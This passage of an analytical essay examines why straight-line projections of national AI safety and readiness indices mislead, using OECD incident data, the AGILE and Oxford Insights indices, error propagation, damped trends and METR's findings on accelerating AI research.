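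The OECD then changed its method. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it has used language models to classify events since November 2024 and is reclassifying older ones in the same way. In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm). The six counts in the table add up to 13,469. If reclassification had left those unchanged, the monitor would have added only about 250 entries a month since then, compared with about 800 a month in 2024. It seems unlikely that incidents fell by two thirds while AI spread so widely, so the new method probably counts fewer events or merges more reports into one.

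Anyone who responded to the surge by drawing a new line through 2023 and 2024 would have overestimated later incidents. That line predicts about 28,000 incidents for 2025 and 2026 together, far more than the monitor now lists for all years.

The total also hides different trends. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some come and go. A usable series would need the same classifier for every year and a measure of how much AI people use. It might also count only deaths and other harms serious enough that the press would have reported them in 2019 too.

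### The American lead over China

The American lead on the Chinese innovation index that 刘 reported on looks like a much better candidate. A line fitted to the three values (22.02, 19.96 and 17.95 points for 2023 to 2025) falls by 2.04 points a year and misses each of them by less than 0.02. It reaches zero around 2034:

2025 + 17.94 / 2.035 = 2033.8

The straight line fits very well, but three points are not enough to show that the trend is linear. A curve in which the lead shrinks by about 9.7 per cent each year passes through the first and last values and misses the middle one by only 0.08 points. On that curve, the United States still leads by about 7 points in 2034, and its lead never reaches zero.

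Small errors in the gap can also shift the projected crossing by years. If each year's gap has a standard error of 1 point, the fitted annual change has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Even if progress really is linear, the crossing could fall anywhere from mid-2031, if the annual change is one standard error faster than the fitted one, to mid-2038, if it is one standard error slower.

The steady total also combines movements in opposite directions. The gap shrank by more than 10 points on several indicators, including AI patents per head and open-source activity, but widened on venture capital. If investment matters more in future, the total could change direction without any indicator departing from its trend. The projection makes sense only if the institute scored all three years with the same indicators.

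The index mainly measures innovation. It covers at most one of the four dimensions of AI safety, international cooperation, and only as part of a dimension on cooperation and exchange. Even a correct forecast that China will draw level on the index in 2034 would be no evidence of which country will be safer.

### Indicators that cannot rise any further

A straight-line projection can exceed an indicator's maximum score. All 40 countries in the AGILE Index already have the full 100 points for having a national AI strategy. South Africa rose from 0 to 100 between the two editions, so a straight line would give it 200 in the third.

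A new strategy can add up to 3.6 points to a country's AGILE total, but only once. If a forecaster projects the total in a straight line, those points become part of the annual trend, and the country appears to gain them again in every later edition. The mistake is easy to miss in a total, whereas in a single indicator it would produce an impossible score such as 200.

Countries that are catching up can gain quickly on yes-or-no indicators by adopting a strategy, setting up an institute and signing declarations. After that they have to enforce laws and test AI systems, which takes longer and which the index may not measure. Their scores will therefore probably rise more slowly, even if their governments work as hard as before.

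Once every country has met an indicator, an index's builders can replace it with a harder one. The AGILE Index, for example, also measures whether a strategy has a concrete implementation plan. But each replacement changes what the total measures. Keeping the old indicator preserves the series but makes it less informative.

### A new question from Oxford Insights

Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, which mainly covers governance, may not provide a reliable trend, even though it has appeared eight times, more than any of the AI safety indices. In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) changed the question the index is meant to answer.

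Earlier editions assessed how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new one asks to what extent a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". Iida and colleagues give three reasons:

- AI can benefit people in other ways than through public services, and governments can help as buyers, developers or promoters.
- Governments also have to limit the harm that AI does.
- Governments want broader advice from the index.

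These are good reasons, and the second makes the index more relevant to safety. The index now has 69 indicators and six pillars, up from three pillars in the previous edition. One of the new pillars, resilience, covers preparation for risks to national safety and security.

China rose from 23rd place in 2024 to eighth in 2025. A straight-line projection would put it at −7 in 2026, which is an impossible rank. Some of the rise may be real, since Iida and colleagues point to growing evidence of Chinese research and cheap, capable models. They also think the index still understates China's position because so little information is available to outsiders. But a reader can't tell how much of the rise is due to the new question.

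Oxford Insights could make its scores comparable across years by scoring earlier years with the new indicators, where the data exist. The SDG Index did this for its rankings for the first time in 2026. Unless Oxford Insights does the same, a forecaster should start a new series in 2025, which leaves a single edition and no trend. The same applies to the AGILE Index, because its scores also depend on which countries are included.

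### How measurement error grows

Even if none of this went wrong, two editions would not be enough for a long projection. Suppose that a country scores 50 in one edition and 52 a year later. The projection for five years after the second edition is:

52 + 5 × (52 − 50) = 62

The projection equals 6 × 52 − 5 × 50. It multiplies the second score by 6 and the first by −5, so it magnifies any error in either score. If the score of 52 is 2 points too high, the projection is 12 points too high.

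Now let the errors in the two scores be independent, with a standard error of 2 points each. For a projection h years ahead, the standard error is:

2 × √((1 + h)² + h²)

With h = 5, this is 2 × √61, or about 15.6 points. The 95 per cent range is about 31 points either side of 62, so the country could end up anywhere from 31 to 93, which covers most of the scale.

Assuming an error of 2 points is modest, because counting the EU's AI Act would change some countries' scores in the *Global Index for AI Safety* by 8.3 points with equal weights.

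A line fitted to more yearly editions is much more precise. The table gives its standard error, assuming the same 2-point error in each score.

| Number of editions | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

These figures assume that the true path is straight, so real errors will be larger. The error also depends on the time between the scores, not just their number. With only two scores ten years apart, as in the SDG Index's formula, the standard error five years ahead is about 3.2 points.

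Errors in successive editions are rarely independent. An index that wrongly counts Argentina's police unit as a safety institute will probably do so again, and an error that stays the same cancels out of the trend. If the errors in two yearly editions have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of a projection five years ahead falls from 15.6 points to 5.3.

Correcting the mistake in only the latest edition would distort the projection. If removing the unit lowered Argentina's score from 27.9 to 11.2, a straight line would project a score of −5.5 for the following edition, although only a researcher's judgment had changed. An index builder who corrects an error should therefore correct the earlier editions too.

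### How the AGILE Index fills gaps with growth rates

The AGILE Index uses a different kind of projection for missing data. If a country has a figure for last year but not for this year, Zeng and colleagues calculate the indicator's average growth rate across all countries and apply it to the old figure:

estimate = last year's figure × (1 + average growth rate)

This method is proportional, so if patents grew by 30 per cent on average, a country with 100 patents gets an estimate of 130 and one with 1,000 gets 1,300. A linear method would add the same number to both. The choice may not matter much over one year, but the gap between the two methods widens each year. After five years, 100 patents become 371 with proportional growth and 250 with a steady gain of 30 a year.

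Proportional growth makes sense for patents, papers and investment, since large countries usually add more of them than small ones. It suits percentages less well, because the estimate can exceed 100 per cent. For example, if 80 per cent of a country's firms use AI and the average growth rate is 30 per cent, the estimate is 104 per cent.

Small countries can also distort the average growth rate. Suppose that patents grow by 5 per cent in four countries, and that a fifth goes from one patent to five, a rise of 400 per cent. The average is 84 per cent, so a country with thousands of patents and a missing figure would get an estimate nearly twice last year's. The median, 5 per cent, would be much safer. With either rate, a country that had no patents last year would get an estimate of zero.

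The method also credits a country with other countries' progress. If its government stopped publishing a figure because it was falling, the estimate could still show a rise. A forecaster who later fitted a line to the series would be basing the projection partly on values that were themselves projected, so estimated values should be excluded from any trend calculation.

The United Nations uses proportional rates for another purpose, to assess progress on goals without a numerical target. The UN Statistics Division's *Technical Note for Progress Assessment 2026* (2026) calculates the compound annual growth rate and treats 2 per cent a year as on track if a rise is desirable. A rise from 50 to 60 over ten years is 1.8 per cent a year, which counts as moderate progress. So does a rise from 10 to 12, although it is only a fifth as large in points. Unlike a rule based on points, a proportional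 rule rates the same gain in points more highly if a country started lower.

### Alternatives to a straight line

The table applies four methods to the country that scored 50 and then 52, with the same 2-point errors.

| Method | Score five years later | Standard error from measurement alone |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 52.0 | 2.0 |
| Damped trend | 57.4 | 9.1 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | 61.8 | 14.8 |
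| Straight line | 62.0 | 15.6 |

**No change.** The simplest forecast is that the score stays at 52. It will be wrong if the country really is improving, but it avoids magnifying errors. With two editions, it has a smaller expected error than the line unless the true gain is more than about 3.1 points a year:

2² + (5 × gain)² < 61 × 2²

A straight line through two scores ten years apart predicts better than assuming no change once the true gain exceeds about half a point a year. On a shortened version of the SDG Index, India gained 9.6 points between 2015 and 2025, so a line would be worth using if the index's errors are of the size assumed here. China gained 5.2 points, which is close to the threshold. Nigeria gained 2.3, and assuming no change would probably do at least as well as a line.

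**Damped trends.** In a damped trend, each year's gain is smaller than the last. If each is 80 per cent of the one before, the example country gains 1.6 points in the first year and 1.28 in the second. Its total gain is 5.4 points after five years and never exceeds 8.

Forecasting competitions favour damped trends, which flatten over time. In these competitions, researchers hide the end of many real series and check which methods predict it best. In the M3 competition, which Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported in 2000, damped trends were more accurate on average than undamped ones across 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics. The later M4 competition gave the same result with 100,000 series. Neither competition used country indices, and the yearly series in M3 had at least 14 values each, so the result is only a rough guide for an index with two editions. But damping helps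 because trends often weaken, and that seems to apply even more strongly to scores with a ceiling.

An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. It suits measures of how a policy spreads, such as the number of countries with an AI strategy. It hardly differs from a straight line in the middle of the scale, but it does near the ceiling. If a country's score rises from 90 to 92 in one year, a line predicts 102 five years later, above the maximum of 100, while an S-curve predicts 97.5.

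The forecaster has to know the ceiling, though. If the highest score countries can reach in practice is 60, the example country gets to 57.6 instead of 61.8. Forecasters can rarely tell from early data where the ceiling is, because curves with low and high ceilings look alike at first.

Much of a readiness score depends on decisions with known dates. South Korea's AI law, for example, was due to take effect in January 2026. Under the 2025 scoring rules, that adds 0.6 points to the country's AGILE total immediately and nothing afterwards. A forecaster can predict such a change better from the legislative calendar than by fitting any curve. If the decision is still open, the forecaster can publish separate scenarios, one in which parliament passes the bill and one in which it doesn't. Scenarios don't give a single number, and people may treat a middle scenario as the forecast even when it is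 no more likely than the others.

**Tests on past editions.** A forecaster can test any of these methods by withholding the latest results and predicting them from earlier ones. For example, the forecaster could use the recalculated SDG scores for 2015 to 2020 to predict the 2025 scores, first with a straight line and then by assuming no change, and compare the average errors. The test should include every country, because it is easy to find a few that moved in a straight line. Brazil would be a useful case because it fell in the rankings and later rose.

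Epoch AI, a research group, fitted several curves to part of the data on what AI systems can do and checked how well each curve predicted the rest. On three of four measures, progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before they answer) and one for other models. The line for other models was a half to a third as steep. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could rule out a single line but could not tell which curve was right.

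Straight-line projections of national AI safety indices can hardly be tested yet, because it takes two editions to draw a line and a third to check it. Even an index covering 40 countries would not provide 40 independent checks, because a change of method affects all the countries' scores at once.

### Readiness can rise and still fall behind

A correct forecast of a country's readiness for AI may be misleading if the risks grow faster than readiness does. The preparation a country needs in 2030 depends on what AI systems can do by then, whereas the target of zero poverty is the same in 2030 as it was in 2015.

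METR, which evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

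If a country is 10 points short of the readiness it needs, and both its score and the needed level rise by 2 points a year, the shortfall stays at 10. The next table shows the shortfall after five years if the needed level starts to rise faster, in proportion to AI progress, while the country still gains 2 points a year.

| Speed of AI progress compared with before | Yearly rise in needed readiness | Shortfall after five years |
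|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1.1 times | 2.2 | 11 |
| 1.4 times | 2.8 | 14 |
| 2 times | 4.0 | 20 |
| 2.9 times | 5.8 | 29 |

METR estimates 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. At twice the earlier speed, the country's score rises by 10 points in five years and its shortfall doubles.

The example is crude, because nobody knows how much readiness a given level of capability requires. A model that is better at mathematics isn't necessarily more dangerous, and faster AI research could also produce better safeguards. The evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. But a government that reports steady progress on its readiness score should at least also report how AI capabilities changed over the same period.

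### When a straight line is defensible

A straight-line forecast is reasonable for the next year or two if the country is well below the maximum score and at least five yearly editions use the same indicators, scale and countries. With five editions and errors of 2 points, the standard error two years ahead is about 2.7 points. The forecaster should publish that uncertainty, check that a straight line would have been more accurate in the past than assuming no change, and adjust separately for laws and institutions with known starting dates.

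A straight-line projection is also useful as a benchmark, even when it is a poor forecast. The SDG Index mostly uses it this way, to show that a country's past pace would not be enough to meet its targets. If a government needs 10 more points by 2030 and has been gaining one a year, it has to do something differently, whatever the shape of the curve.

None of the national AI safety indices has five comparable editions. The *Global Index for AI Safety* has one, and the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI each have two that differ in method. The World Internet Conference plans a new assessment every year, so the fifth edition could appear in 2030. A forecaster could then reasonably project the share of countries with an A for reporting incidents, if the conditions for an A have not changed.
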